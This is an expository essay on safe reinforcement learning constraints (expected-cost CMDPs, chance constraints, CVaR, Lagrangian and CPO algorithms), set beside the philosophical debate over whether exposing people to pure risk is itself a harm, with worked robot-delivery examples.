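# Chance Constraints, Conditional Value at Risk and Constrained Markov Decision Processes as Models of Risk as a Harm

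## Policies, costs and risk: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns how to act from the results of its own actions. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on the damage those actions may do. Three kinds of limit are common in the literature. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) caps the expected cost of a run, a chance constraint caps the probability of a bad run, and a conditional value at risk (CVaR) constraint caps the average cost of the worst runs. All three limit risk, but moral philosophers disagree about whether exposing a person to risk is itself a harm, even if no injury follows.

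### Agents, environments and policies

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). The standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) illustrates it with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. At each step the agent, here the robot, receives a description of its situation, called the state, which in this example is whether its battery charge is high or low. It then takes an action, which can be to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, return to base and recharge. One step later it receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. Each can gives a reward of 1, and a flat battery, after which somebody has to rescue the robot, gives a reward of −3.

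Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after an action. If the robot searches when its charge is high, the charge stays high with some fixed probability and otherwise drops to low, and searching on a low charge may drain the battery completely. The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the battery also wears out with age, a state that records only "high" or "low" no longer meets the requirement.

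A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. One example is "search on a high charge, recharge on a low one". A policy can also pick among the actions at random with stated probabilities. Many tasks divide into episodes, such as games or deliveries, each of which starts afresh. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and the agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected return. Researchers often discount later rewards. Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. Many papers discount costs in the same way, but the examples below do not need discounting.

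### Cost as a separate signal

In the can-collecting example, safety is part of the reward because one rescue cancels the reward from three cans. The designer has set an exchange rate between rescues and cans, and if cans are plentiful enough, the best policy will sometimes run the battery flat. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" states the general idea that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward.

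Safe reinforcement learning usually gives the agent two signals at each step, a reward to maximize and a cost to constrain (*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, 2026). One practical reason for keeping them separate is that it is hard to decide how much reward should offset a unit of cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) tried subtracting a fixed penalty for cost from the reward on Ant-Circle, a simulated task for a four-legged robot. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the learned policies earned high reward but incurred massive costs, while with a coefficient of 5 they kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. This is only one task in an older paper, but Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. They prefer explicit constraints because penalties in the reward leave the designer to balance performance against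 safety by hand. A constraint still requires human judgement, since someone has to choose the budget *d*, the amount of cost it allows, but the designer can state that judgement in units of cost without first converting them into units of reward.

Somebody also has to decide what incurs a cost. Tomilin and colleagues assign costs to hitting an obstacle, exceeding a speed limit, rising above a set height, touching the ground with a restricted limb and leaving a permitted area. In the locomotion tasks of *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), a robot incurs a cost of 1 on every step above a speed threshold. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps and the budget is 25, so a limit on the mean permits 25 steps of speeding per episode on average. The formalism treats speeding and collision costs alike, although a speeding cost applies to dangerous conduct that may injure nobody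 and a collision cost applies to something that has already gone wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) deals with the case in which nobody has specified the cost function and the learner must infer both the costs and the budget.

### From a policy to a distribution of costs

The costs of one episode add up to the episode cost, *C*. If the agent runs the same policy again, *C* may come out differently, because the starting state, the agent's choices and the effects of its actions can all vary by chance. *C* is thus a random quantity with a distribution, and that distribution follows from the parts already described. Take one possible course of events, τ, which starts in state s₀, continues with action a₀, leads to state s₁, and so on. Its probability is a product:

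p(τ) = ρ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here ρ gives the probability of each starting state, π the probability that the policy selects an action in a given state, and P the transition probabilities. The probability that *C* equals some number is the sum of p(τ) over every course of events τ whose costs add up to that number. The distribution of *C* therefore depends on both the agent, through π, and the environment, through P.

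The can-collecting robot illustrates this, using invented figures. Suppose a search on a high charge lowers the charge with probability 0.2, a search on a low charge drains the battery with probability 0.1, and a drained battery costs 1. The robot starts on a high charge and acts twice. If its policy is always to search, *C* is 1 with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and otherwise 0. If its policy is to recharge whenever the charge is low, *C* is always 0. If the robot has an old battery that a search on a low charge drains half the time, the probability of a cost under the always-search policy rises from 0.02 to 0.10, even though the policy is the same.

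Every limit on cost restricts some feature of this distribution, such as its mean, the probability that *C* exceeds the budget, or the average of its upper end. *SteinGate* (2026) gives a fairly general method, which is to apply a function h to the episode cost and limit the expected value of the result. If h leaves *C* unchanged, this limits the expected cost. If h jumps from 0 to 1 where *C* passes the budget, it limits the probability of exceeding the budget. The paper itself uses smooth functions that approximate the jump.

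The mean is the most widely adopted choice, according to Tomilin and colleagues, but a policy can keep its mean cost within budget and still far exceed the budget in some episodes. Tetteh and Fleming imagine a policy that costs nothing in 90 episodes out of 100 and costs 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, although one episode in ten costs four times the budget. They found a similar pattern in trained agents. On a simulated navigation task with hazards, the algorithm from the 2017 paper produced policies with a mean cost of 19 and an average cost of 139 in the worst tenth of episodes. These figures average only three training runs, and the policies earned little reward, so the exact size of the gap deserves little weight, but the arithmetic of the imagined policy shows that such a gap can exist. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026)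 states that its own limit, the standard one on expected cost, does not guarantee that each run stays within budget.

### Risk and severity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007, revised 2022) lists five common technical meanings of "risk". One is the probability of an unwanted event, as when a doctor says the risk that smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life is about 50%. Another is an expectation value, the probability of the event multiplied by a measure of its severity. The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American report on nuclear power, introduced this meaning into risk analysis, where it is now standard. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* gives the comparison of nuclear energy with fossil fuels as a typical application.

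Here risk means the probability of a bad outcome, and severity, or how bad the outcome is, is treated separately. Their product, the expected harm, is useful but hides differences that people may care about. For example, a one in ten chance of an injury and a one in a thousand chance of an injury a hundred times worse have the same expected harm. Anyone who thinks one of these is worse to impose on a person needs both the probability and the severity to distinguish them.

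### Objective and epistemic probability

Probability also has more than one meaning. Objective probability, or chance, depends on facts about the world. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) gives the example of the physical chance that a radioactive atom will decay in the next minute. Some philosophers explain objective probability as a frequency and others as a propensity, meaning a tendency of the physical set-up. Epistemic probability describes how confident a person is, such as a supporter who expects one football team to beat another, or how strongly a body of evidence supports a conclusion.

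How likely people think an event is can vary independently of its objective chance. In an example from *Probability and Chance*, meteorologists mistakenly announce a hurricane, and their listeners confidently expect it even though its physical chance is very low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with the grass snake, which has no poison. Someone who does not know this is uncertain whether the snake could poison her, but she runs no risk of poisoning in the ordinary, objective sense of the word.

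Reinforcement learning makes a similar distinction between the environment's true transition probabilities and the agent's estimates of them. Given the true probabilities, a programmer can compute the value of a policy by dynamic programming. Without them, the agent must estimate values or policies from sampled experience, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, and Murphy notes that this is the typical situation. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) write P for the true transition probabilities and P̂ for the frequencies that the learner observes in a sample. Their safety condition concerns P, but the learner has only P̂ and a measure of how far it may be from P. An agent that estimates costs directly from past episodes, without a model, faces the same difficulty because it has seen only a finite number of episodes.

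Finite samples are especially poor guides to rare events. If an accident happens on one trip in a hundred, the probability that fifty independent trips pass without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. An agent that estimated the chance of an accident by counting accidents over those fifty trips would therefore put it at zero more often than not. More data would help, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people very rarely know probabilities with certainty outside textbook cases such as fair dice and coins. Treating a decision's probabilities as known is therefore a simplification.

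### Three routes for a delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot can take any of three routes to the same address, for the same reward. Each delivery is one episode, and the policy is the choice of route. Cost measures injury to passers-by, in arbitrary units. The probabilities are objective, meaning that they are properties of the routes and don't depend on the robot's model.

| Route | Episode cost | Mean cost | Expected record over 1,000 deliveries |
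|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 with probability 0.10, otherwise 0 | 1 | 100 injuries costing 10 each |
| B | 100 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 | 1 | 10 injuries costing 100 each |
| C | always 1 | 1 | 1,000 injuries costing 1 each |

The mean costs are equal because 0.10 × 10 and 0.01 × 100 both equal 1, and each route has an expected total cost of 1,000 over a thousand deliveries. A delivery by Route A is ten times as likely to injure someone as one by Route B, but the injury is a tenth as severe. Route C always causes a slight injury. Because of these differences, some constraints will allow a route that others rule out.

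Their disagreement raises a moral question. Is a route ruled out only because of the injuries expected there, or because exposing passers-by to risk is a harm in itself, even on the 99 deliveries in 100 by Route B that injure nobody? A second question is what happens to a limit that depends on probabilities, since the robot has to act on estimates of them. Those estimates may be wrong, and they may change as the robot gathers information even though the streets stay the same.

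## Is exposing someone to risk already a harm?

On most deliveries by Route B the robot injures nobody, and the passers-by may never learn that they were in danger. Philosophers call a risk pure if it causes no injury or loss and the person exposed to it doesn't know about it. A pedestrian who is frightened when she sees the robot coming has suffered something, but her fright comes from being aware of the risk. A pure risk causes neither injury nor fright, so if it harms the person at all, the harm must lie in the risk itself. The literature calls this risk-harm, and distinguishes it from outcome-harm, which is the injury or loss that a risk could lead to.

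In *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, Bowen (2022) uses a starker case. While a woman is asleep, her housemate enters the room, points a revolver at her and plays one round of Russian roulette. The gun does not fire, and the housemate never plays again. Bowen assumes everyone will think this matters morally. The dispute is about why, and the simplest explanation is that the housemate harmed her.

That explanation would be convenient, because harm already plays a large part in law and ethics. Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, the state may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, generally requires a claimant to show that she suffered harm. If risk is a harm, both can apply to the housemate's case unchanged. But Rowe notes in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021) that many more actions would then call for compensation.

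Most parties to the debate use the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to a legitimate interest. The most relevant interests here are what he calls welfare interests, such as health and freedom from coercion, which people need whatever else they want from life. A pure risk doesn't change a person's body, property or state of mind, so anyone who believes in risk-harm has to name something else that the risk sets back.

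### Preferences and the defective aeroplane

Claire Finkelstein proposed in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that exposing people to risk harms them by frustrating a preference. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari 2021) describes her example of a man who flies passengers in an aeroplane whose engine he has neglected to repair. Fatal crashes are more frequent among people who fly in such aeroplanes than among people who fly in sound ones, and the passengers would rather belong to the second group. Finkelstein uses a theory of well-being on which a person's life goes worse when the world does not match her preferences. On this theory, the pilot has harmed every passenger, even if the aeroplane lands safely.

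Whether a risk harms someone by frustrating a preference depends on which preference is meant. If it is a preference to face no risk at all, people harm one another constantly, because nearly every action carries some risk for somebody. If it is a preference against one particular risk, such as that of flying with a faulty engine, a baby on board is not harmed, because she has no such preference, and neither is a thrill-seeker who enjoys the danger. Maheshwari also considers a plain preference not to be injured, and finds that it ignores the size of the risk. On the usual theories, the badness of a frustrated preference is its strength multiplied by its duration. A passenger whose wish to avoid injury has a strength of 10 would therefore suffer 10 units of harm in an hour, whether the risk was 50% or 1%.

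One repair is to ask what the passengers would prefer if they knew the facts. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek objects that risk disappears for someone who knows everything, because she knows whether the aeroplane will crash. Bowen answers on Finkelstein's behalf that the passengers could know all about the engine without knowing whether the aeroplane will crash.

His own objection is harder to answer. People want some things for their own sake and others only as a means. If a man hopes for snow so that he can go skiing, and it snows but he never goes, the snow has done him no good even though he got what he hoped for. Most people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid injury, so when an aeroplane lands safely, the passengers have kept what they cared about. Bowen allows that some people may dislike risk for its own sake, and that risk might harm them. But the housemate's act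 seems just as serious whether or not the sleeping woman is one of them. Zhou (2024) still defends the preference account in *Undesirably risky affairs*, but concedes that it is widely unpopular.

### The reference-class problem

Finkelstein measures risk by relative frequency, which is how often members of a group, or reference class, die. Any one person belongs to many reference classes. Maheshwari imagines that 50% of people who fly in defective aeroplanes die in a crash, as do 5% of those who fly on a Thursday. On this measure, a passenger in a defective aeroplane on a Thursday faces both a 50% risk and a 5% risk. If she objects only to the 50% risk, the pilot harms her under one description of his act but not under the other. Ordinary harms, such as a stab wound in the leg, do not depend on how the act is described.

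The defective engine is plainly more relevant than the day of the week. But adding more facts about the engine, the weather and the pilot shrinks the class, and in a class that contains only this flight, the frequency of crashes is either 0 or 1. Somebody has to choose where to stop before that point, and the choice can't be derived from the frequencies themselves. Any account on which the size of the harm depends on a frequency has the same problem. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, goes further and argues that American regulators should stop focusing on frequencies, because that focus has no normative basis.

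### Autonomy and the hidden trap

In *The moral significance of risking* (2012), Oberdiek instead looks for the harm in a person's options. He builds on Joseph Raz's view that people are autonomous only if they have an adequate range of acceptable options. If someone sets a trap on a footpath, walkers can no longer take the path safely, even if they do not know about the trap and nobody steps in it. Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk likewise takes away a safe option and so sets back a nonmaterial interest in autonomy. He does not say that every risk does this, since a trap in a remote forest makes no difference to someone who lives and works in a city.

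This has an advantage over the preference account, because a walker can lose a safe path without having any view about it. But it has trouble with degrees of risk. Maheshwari compares three traps outside a front door, which spring one time in 2, one time in 20 and one time in 200. Oberdiek locates the loss in the mere possibility of injury, which all three traps create, so his account makes them equally harmful. A defender could say that a likelier trap makes the option worse, but probability would then matter in a way that Oberdiek says it does not.

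Some victims also have no options to lose. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, imagines someone who fires a gun at a patient in a coma. The patient could not have moved, yet the risk to her still seems to matter. Babies and the sleeping woman in the roulette case, who was not choosing anything at the time, raise the same problem. The explanation seems to miss the point even when the victim is awake, since a person who has just survived an attempted murder would hardly complain that the gunman had deprived her of the option of stepping to the left.

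### Dignity and deliberate risks

Placani thinks that the gunman sets back the victim's interest in dignity, which is an interest in having others respect her equal moral worth. She defends this claim only for risks that one person imposes on another deliberately, without consent and with the aim of causing harm. Anyone who acts with that aim treats the other person as a target, and the victim has suffered this treatment even before a shot is fired. In one of her examples, a daughter aims at her mother from a distance, intending to kill her, but cannot shoot because a car blocks her view. On this account, the mother is worse off than before even though she is physically unhurt.

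The restriction leaves out many risks, including those imposed by the man with the faulty engine and by drunk drivers, who don't aim at anyone's death. Placani thinks that reckless and negligent risks can damage dignity too, but leaves open which of them do. Bowen finds it odd that, on the dignity account, the risk of a falling tree harms a walker only if a person is behind it, since a tree that falls in the wind can harm her just as much as one that someone drops on her. He also thinks the account gets the explanation backwards, because endangering people is disrespectful only if there is already a duty not to do it.

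Rowe's objection is more damaging. A gunman who mistakes a blank for a live round when loading his gun shows his victim the same contempt as one whose gun can kill. If the affront is as great when there is no chance of injury, it comes from the act and not from the risk.

### Does risk add to the harm of an injury?

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, holds that every harm is a setback to an interest but that some setbacks to interests are not harms. According to Placani, he applies this to risk by counting only setbacks to core interests as harms, among them life, health and freedom from severe pain. A person also has an interest in others not endangering her, but this derives from her core interest in avoiding injury, so a setback to it is not itself a harm. Placani replies that Perry assumes from the start that risking sets back no core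 interest, which is the point in dispute. Her criticism is fair, but Perry's view has the same basis as the objection about the skier, that safety matters because injury does. A defender of risk-harm needs some reason to think that safety also matters by itself.

Bowen adds an argument that applies whichever interest the defender chooses. An attacker exposes one victim to a 0.5 chance of electrocution and another to a 0.25 chance. Both victims then receive the same shock, which counts as a harm of 100 to each. For simplicity, the risk-harm is the probability multiplied by 100.

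| | First victim | Second victim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the shock | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Risk-harm alone | 50 | 25 |
| Total, if risk-harm and injury add up | 150 | 125 |
| Total, if the injury absorbs the risk-harm | 100 | 100 |
| What the shock adds, if it absorbs the risk-harm | 50 | 75 |

If the two harms add up, the first victim has suffered more than the second, although their injuries are identical. He finds this implausible, especially when the cause is natural. Few people would think that lightning harms someone more because she was more likely to be struck. Finkelstein and Placani both reply that the injury absorbs the earlier risk-harm, as a plant incorporates the seed it grew from. The totals are then equal, but this reply implies that the same shock adds less harm to the victim who was in greater danger, as the last row of the table shows.

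The argument rests on an intuition about total harm, and a defender of risk-harm could accept the totals of 150 and 125 because each victim was both exposed to risk and injured. That is not absurd when the attacker acts deliberately, since the first victim may well have the greater grievance. But Bowen can explain the grievance without risk-harm, by saying that the attacker wronged her more. Any model that penalizes both exposure and injury has to either add the two penalties when the injury occurs or treat the exposure penalty as already included in the injury penalty.

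Maheshwari concludes that risk harms people only through its effects, such as fear or the trouble of taking precautions. Pure risks, which have no such effects, are never harmful on this view. A driver who speeds toward a blindfolded pedestrian causes her no distress, though he still seems to wrong her. Even when someone is distressed, the risk itself is not always the cause. If she believes that a reckless driver has a one in two chance of hitting her, when the true chance is one in a thousand, she may be suffering from her own overestimate.

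### Rowe's two cases

The arguments so far leave open whether the probability that supposedly does the harm is subjective or objective. Rowe considers both and argues that neither can interfere with anyone's interests.

He calls his first case Russian Roulette Aggressor. Adam is sitting on a park bench and has not noticed Beth. She loads a six-shooter with one round that she believes is live, aims at Adam intending to kill him, and pulls the trigger. The round is a blank. Beth reasonably believes that Adam has a one in six chance of dying, so on a subjective understanding of probability she imposes a risk of one in six. But Adam would have been unhurt even if the gun had fired. The risk exists only as a degree of belief, or credence, in Beth's mind, and a credence cannot set back Adam's interests.

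This objection is aimed at Oberdiek, who measures risk by the evidence that a reasonable person would use. He could answer that an interest in having safe options is not a material thing, so it can be set back without anything touching Adam. But although a real trap makes a path unsafe, a mistaken belief in one does not, and the bench was as safe as it had ever been. Adam might be terrified if he noticed the gun, but then the risk would no longer be pure.

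The second case, Deadly Bingo, concerns objective probability. Beth has built a lottery machine with twenty balls and connected it to a loaded gun pointed at Adam. If ball number 13 comes out, the gun fires. Rowe supposes that a different ball comes out and asks when Beth begins to harm Adam.

She cannot have harmed him by building the machine, because there is no risk until she turns it on. The harm also can't begin when a ball comes out, because no risk remains by then. So if the risk harms him, the harm must begin when she presses the start button. Now suppose that a perfect predictor, who knows all the causes at work, can tell that number 13 will not come out. The predictor's knowledge changes nothing in the machine. If the risk were itself a harm, it would be rational to want to remove it. But a rational guardian of Adam's interests who shared the predictor's knowledge would pay nothing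 to have the machine stopped. If someone replies that the risk harms Adam because people in general can't make such predictions, then the harm depends on what people know, and the first case applies again.

### Stefánsson's reply

Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* (2024), grants that in a deterministic world, where earlier causes fix everything that happens, these objections work well against both private beliefs and relative frequencies. He proposes using the philosopher Richard Bradley's understanding of probability instead, in which the objective probability of an event is the degree of belief an ideal reasoner would have in it if she knew as much about the relevant facts as it is possible to know.

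Facts about the world fix the probability, much as they fix the temperature, whether or not such a reasoner exists. A high probability of a heart attack can set back someone's interest in safety even if she never finds out about her condition, just as a high temperature can make it unsafe for her to go running. The objection from the blank cartridge does not apply, since the risk does not exist only in somebody's mind. Stefánsson also doubts in a footnote that things in another person's mind are always irrelevant to someone's interests, since Adam might have a legitimate interest in Beth loving him.

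He holds that Beth harms Adam as soon as she presses the button, provided that this gives number 13 some chance of coming out. The case of the perfect predictor cannot show that real risks are harmless. If perfect prediction is possible, the ideal reasoner can do it too, and she will be certain that number 13 is not coming. The probability is then zero, so Adam faces no risk.

This answers both objections as Rowe states them, but it means that fewer cases count as pure risks. In the revolver case, the ideal reasoner knows that the round is a blank, so Beth imposes no risk on Adam at all. The problem is more serious if the world is deterministic and an ideal reasoner could work out the future from the present, because every probability is then 0 or 1. A pure risk is by definition one that never leads to injury, so its probability would always have been 0, and there would have been no risk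 to count as a harm. Stefánsson says that his conclusion holds whether or not the world is deterministic. In a deterministic world, though, it can hold only if there are limits to what even an ideal reasoner could know, and he does not say what those limits are.

Even if a risk is a fact about Adam's situation, that fact may also not be bad for him. A guardian without the predictor's knowledge would pay to remove a one in twenty chance of his death, but she would do so even if only the death mattered. The reply depends on an interest in safety, and it gives no reason to think that this interest is more than derivative, which Perry says is not enough for harm.

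### Wrong without being harmful

None of these critics thinks it is permissible to play Russian roulette with a housemate. Harming and wronging are different, and either can occur without the other. A person who fights off an attacker harms him without wronging him, and a falling tree can harm a walker without anyone being wronged. Beth wrongs Adam even though her blank could not have killed him.

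If risking can be wrong without being harmful, something else has to explain the wrong. Bowen mentions one possible explanation, that people's duties depend on the evidence. On the best evidence, the housemate's game had a one in six chance of killing someone and no benefit. He also sketches another, that people have a right that others should not easily have been able to harm them. He borrows an image from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who compares a ball balanced on the tip of a cone with a ball at the bottom of a hole. Neither ball falls, but the one on the cone easily could have. The sleeping woman was like the ball on the cone, because the gun would have killed her if the chamber had held a bullet.

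Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, uses what is wrong with an act to explain what is wrong with risking it, so what is wrong with killing explains what is wrong with risking someone's death. In law, Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, propose letting people sue over unreasonable risks even where no harm has occurred. People would then be able to sue without having to call the risk a harm.

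The case that imposing a risk can be wrong is much stronger than the case that it is itself a harm. Zhou, who defends risk-harm, describes the opposing view as dominant. A limit on risk can therefore be justified even if the exposure itself is not a harm. The limit would then express a duty not to endanger people rather than count a harm, which has a victim and a size and can call for compensation.

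### Five tests for a formal model

A mathematical model can treat risk as a harm whether or not philosophers are right to treat it as one. Five questions help to decide whether a given model does.

1. Does risk count when no injury follows? On Finkelstein's account, passengers who land safely in the defective aeroplane have still suffered a harm. A model of risk-harm must therefore record something against that flight, even though nobody died.

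2. Does it count in degree? A 50% risk of an injury should weigh more than a 1% risk of the same injury, which is where the comparison with a trap ran into difficulty.

3. Does the model assign the risk to particular people? A harm always happens to somebody. If ten people each face a 1% chance of injury, the expected number of injuries is 0.1, and it is also 0.1 if one person faces a 10% chance. The totals are equal, but in the second case a single person bears all of the risk.

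4. Against what baseline does it measure the risk? Passengers in a sound aeroplane face some danger too, so the pilot is answerable at most for the increase. Perry distinguishes a counterfactual baseline, which is how the person would otherwise have fared, from a historical one, which is how she was faring before. The two can disagree. If two separate fires reach a house and either would have destroyed it, the person who lit one of them has left the owner no worse off than he would have been, but worse off than he was.

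5. Whose probabilities does it use? For Beth and her revolver the answer is one in six on her own evidence and zero for an ideally informed reasoner. Rowe warns that an account based on objective risk will struggle to guide action, because people typically cannot tell how large the objective risk is. A learning agent with only estimated probabilities is in the same position.

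## Limits on expected cost: constrained Markov decision processes

In a CMDP, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that keep the expected episode cost within the budget:

maximize E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *d*

Here *R* is the return, and both expectations depend on the policy. A designer can add further costs, each with its own budget, such as one limit on collisions and another on speeding. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed making this formulation the standard way to state safety requirements for agents that learn by trial and error.

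All three delivery routes have a mean cost of 1, so they all pass if the budget *d* is at least 1 and all fail if it is lower. They also earn the same reward, so the model gives no basis for choosing among them. A designer who thinks that one severe injury is worse than ten slight ones can reflect that in the cost function. If an injury on Route B had a cost of 150 instead of 100, the route's mean cost would be 1.5 and it would fail with *d* = 1. But the designer has to make that judgement when setting the costs, because the constraint depends only on their average.

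### Why the problem is tractable

At first sight, expected cost is a complicated function of the policy. The probability of a course of events contains a factor π for every step, so a change to the policy in one state alters the chance of reaching every later state. The problem becomes much simpler if the unknowns are visit frequencies. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times per episode that the agent takes action a in state s. Researchers call these numbers the occupancy measure. If c(s, a) and r(s, a) are the expected cost and reward of one such step, then

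E[*C*] = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) and E[*R*] = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

Both are linear in x. The can-collecting robot that always searches makes an average of 0.2 searches on a low charge per two-step episode. Each has an expected cost of 0.1, so the expected cost per episode is 0.02, as before.

Not every set of numbers x corresponds to a policy, because an agent can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there:

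Σₐ x(s′, a) = ρ(s′) + Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

These equations are also linear. (If episodes have a fixed length, the state has to include the step number.) The whole task is therefore to maximize a linear function under linear equations and inequalities. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve. The solution gives the policy, in which the agent in state s takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the total of x over all actions in s.

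Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) credit this formulation to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs. *Expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* extends it to costs with no lower bound. The linear program still gives the optimal value, and the agent still needs only randomized policies that depend on the present state alone.

### A policy that draws lots

Suppose a robot has two policies available and a budget of 1 for expected cost. The risky policy has an expected reward of 10 and an expected cost of 4, and the safe one has a reward of 2 and no cost. If the robot must commit to one policy, it has to pick the safe one. If it may choose at random before each episode, taking the risky policy with probability p, its expected reward is 2 + 8p and its expected cost is 4p. The best policy within the budget sets p to 0.25, which gives an expected reward of 4. Needing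 to randomize in this way is typical of CMDPs. With a single constraint, under mild conditions, the robot can achieve the best permitted reward by mixing two deterministic policies, though it may not be able to with only one.

The expected cost of the mixture is exactly 1, although no episode has an expected cost of 1. Suppose the cost is injury to pedestrians, and the risky policy takes the robot down a busy street. On three deliveries in four, the robot endangers nobody. On the fourth, the people in that street face a combined expected cost of 4, four times the budget, and the mixture meets the budget only because the safe deliveries bring the average down. If the same people are there every day, the average describes their situation fairly well, because they benefit from the safe deliveries too. A visitor who is there only on the day of a risky delivery does not benefit from the safe ones.

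The visitor's expected cost was also only 1 before the robot drew lots, but the robot draws before it drives, so her expected cost is 4 by the time it turns into her street. If it applied the same budget afresh at that point, it would have to turn back. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) proves the related result that limits on expected frequencies can produce a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to remain optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Limits that apply to each run individually do not have this defect.

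### The multiplier as a price

A linear program needs known transition probabilities and a manageable list of states and actions. Learning agents usually have neither, so most of them use a Lagrangian method, which replaces the constraint with an adjustable penalty. (Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, does so too.) The agent maximizes

E[*R*] − λ(E[*C*] − *d*)

where the multiplier λ is zero or positive. After each round of episodes, the algorithm estimates the mean cost and adjusts λ in proportion to the excess:

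new λ = max(0, λ + β(E[*C*] − *d*))

The constant β sets how quickly λ changes. If cost exceeds the budget, λ rises and the next policy update gives more weight to cost. If cost is below the budget, λ falls until it reaches zero.

In the two-policy example, take β = 0.1 and start with λ = 0. The robot chooses the risky policy, which exceeds the budget by 3, so λ rises by 0.3. After seven rounds λ is 2.1. The risky policy is then worth 10 − 2.1 × 4 = 1.6, which is less than the safe policy's 2, so the robot switches. Each safe round is 1 below budget and lowers λ by 0.1. From then on λ moves between 2.0 and 2.3, and the robot takes the risky policy in one round out of four (if it prefers that policy when the two tie). The long-run average is the optimal mixture, but each of the first seven rounds has four times the permitted cost, which would mean actual injuries if those rounds were real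 deliveries.

At the optimum λ is 2, so the robot acts as if each unit of cost reduced its reward by 2. The risky policy is then worth 10 − 2 × 4 = 2, the same as the safe one, which is why the robot can mix them. The multiplier also measures how much the expected reward rises when the budget is slightly larger. With *d* = 2 the robot could take the risky policy half the time and earn 6 instead of 4, a gain of 2 for one extra unit of budget. With *d* = 5 it could take the risky policy every time and stay within budget, so a larger budget would not increase the reward and λ would be zero.

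OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test tasks, explains the method with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate rather than a fixed fine, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate. In the example with two policies, the fine is hard to guess because the robot always takes the risky policy at a fixed penalty of 1.9 per unit of cost and never takes it at 2.1.

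But λ depends on how much reward the agent gives up to stay within budget, so it does not measure how bad an injury is. It goes up when dangerous conduct earns more reward. If the reward for the risky policy were 18 instead of 10, λ would be 4, although the injuries would be the same.

Giving cost no weight below the limit is harder to accept if the costs are injuries. With *d* = 5, suppose the robot also had a policy with a reward of 9.9 and no cost. It would still choose the risky policy, causing 4 units of expected injury to gain 0.1 units of reward. Ray and colleagues defend this feature of constraints because they think safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. That is plausible for a few steps slightly above a speed threshold, but much less plausible for broken bones, since four are worse than none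 even when both are within the budget.

### The main algorithms and their guarantees

Altman showed that, for finite problems under appropriate conditions, the linear program and its Lagrangian counterpart have the same optimal value. Neural-network policies trained on samples generally do not meet those conditions, and Tetteh and Fleming point out that the Lagrangian method does not guarantee that such policies satisfy even the limit on mean cost.

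The most common version is PPO-Lagrangian. It builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps by limiting how much the probability of each action can change in one update. PPO-Lagrangian estimates how much better or worse than average each action was for reward and for cost, and combines the two estimates using λ. When λ is zero, the update is ordinary PPO on reward alone, as Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) note for their own variant in *BCPPO*.

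The method's weakness is that the multiplier λ adjusts with a delay. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe how the agent behaves unsafely while the multiplier is still small and becomes overcautious once it has grown too large, so costs swing above and below the budget. Some algorithms use a method from industrial control, adjusting λ according to the present excess, the accumulated excess and the rate of change. Belouadah and colleagues add an extra penalty that applies only while the policy is over budget. The penalty is stronger where cost responds weakly to changes in the policy and weaker where a small change would overshoot.

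Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the algorithm from the 2017 paper of that name, does not carry a multiplier over from one update to the next. At each update it looks for the policy with the best predicted reward in a small neighbourhood of the current policy, called the trust region, and accepts only policies whose predicted cost is within budget. If the current policy is over budget and no policy in the neighbourhood would bring it back, the algorithm ignores reward for that update and just reduces cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization* proves a limit on how far one update can overshoot:

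expected cost after the update ≤ *d* + √(2κ) γε / (1 − γ)²

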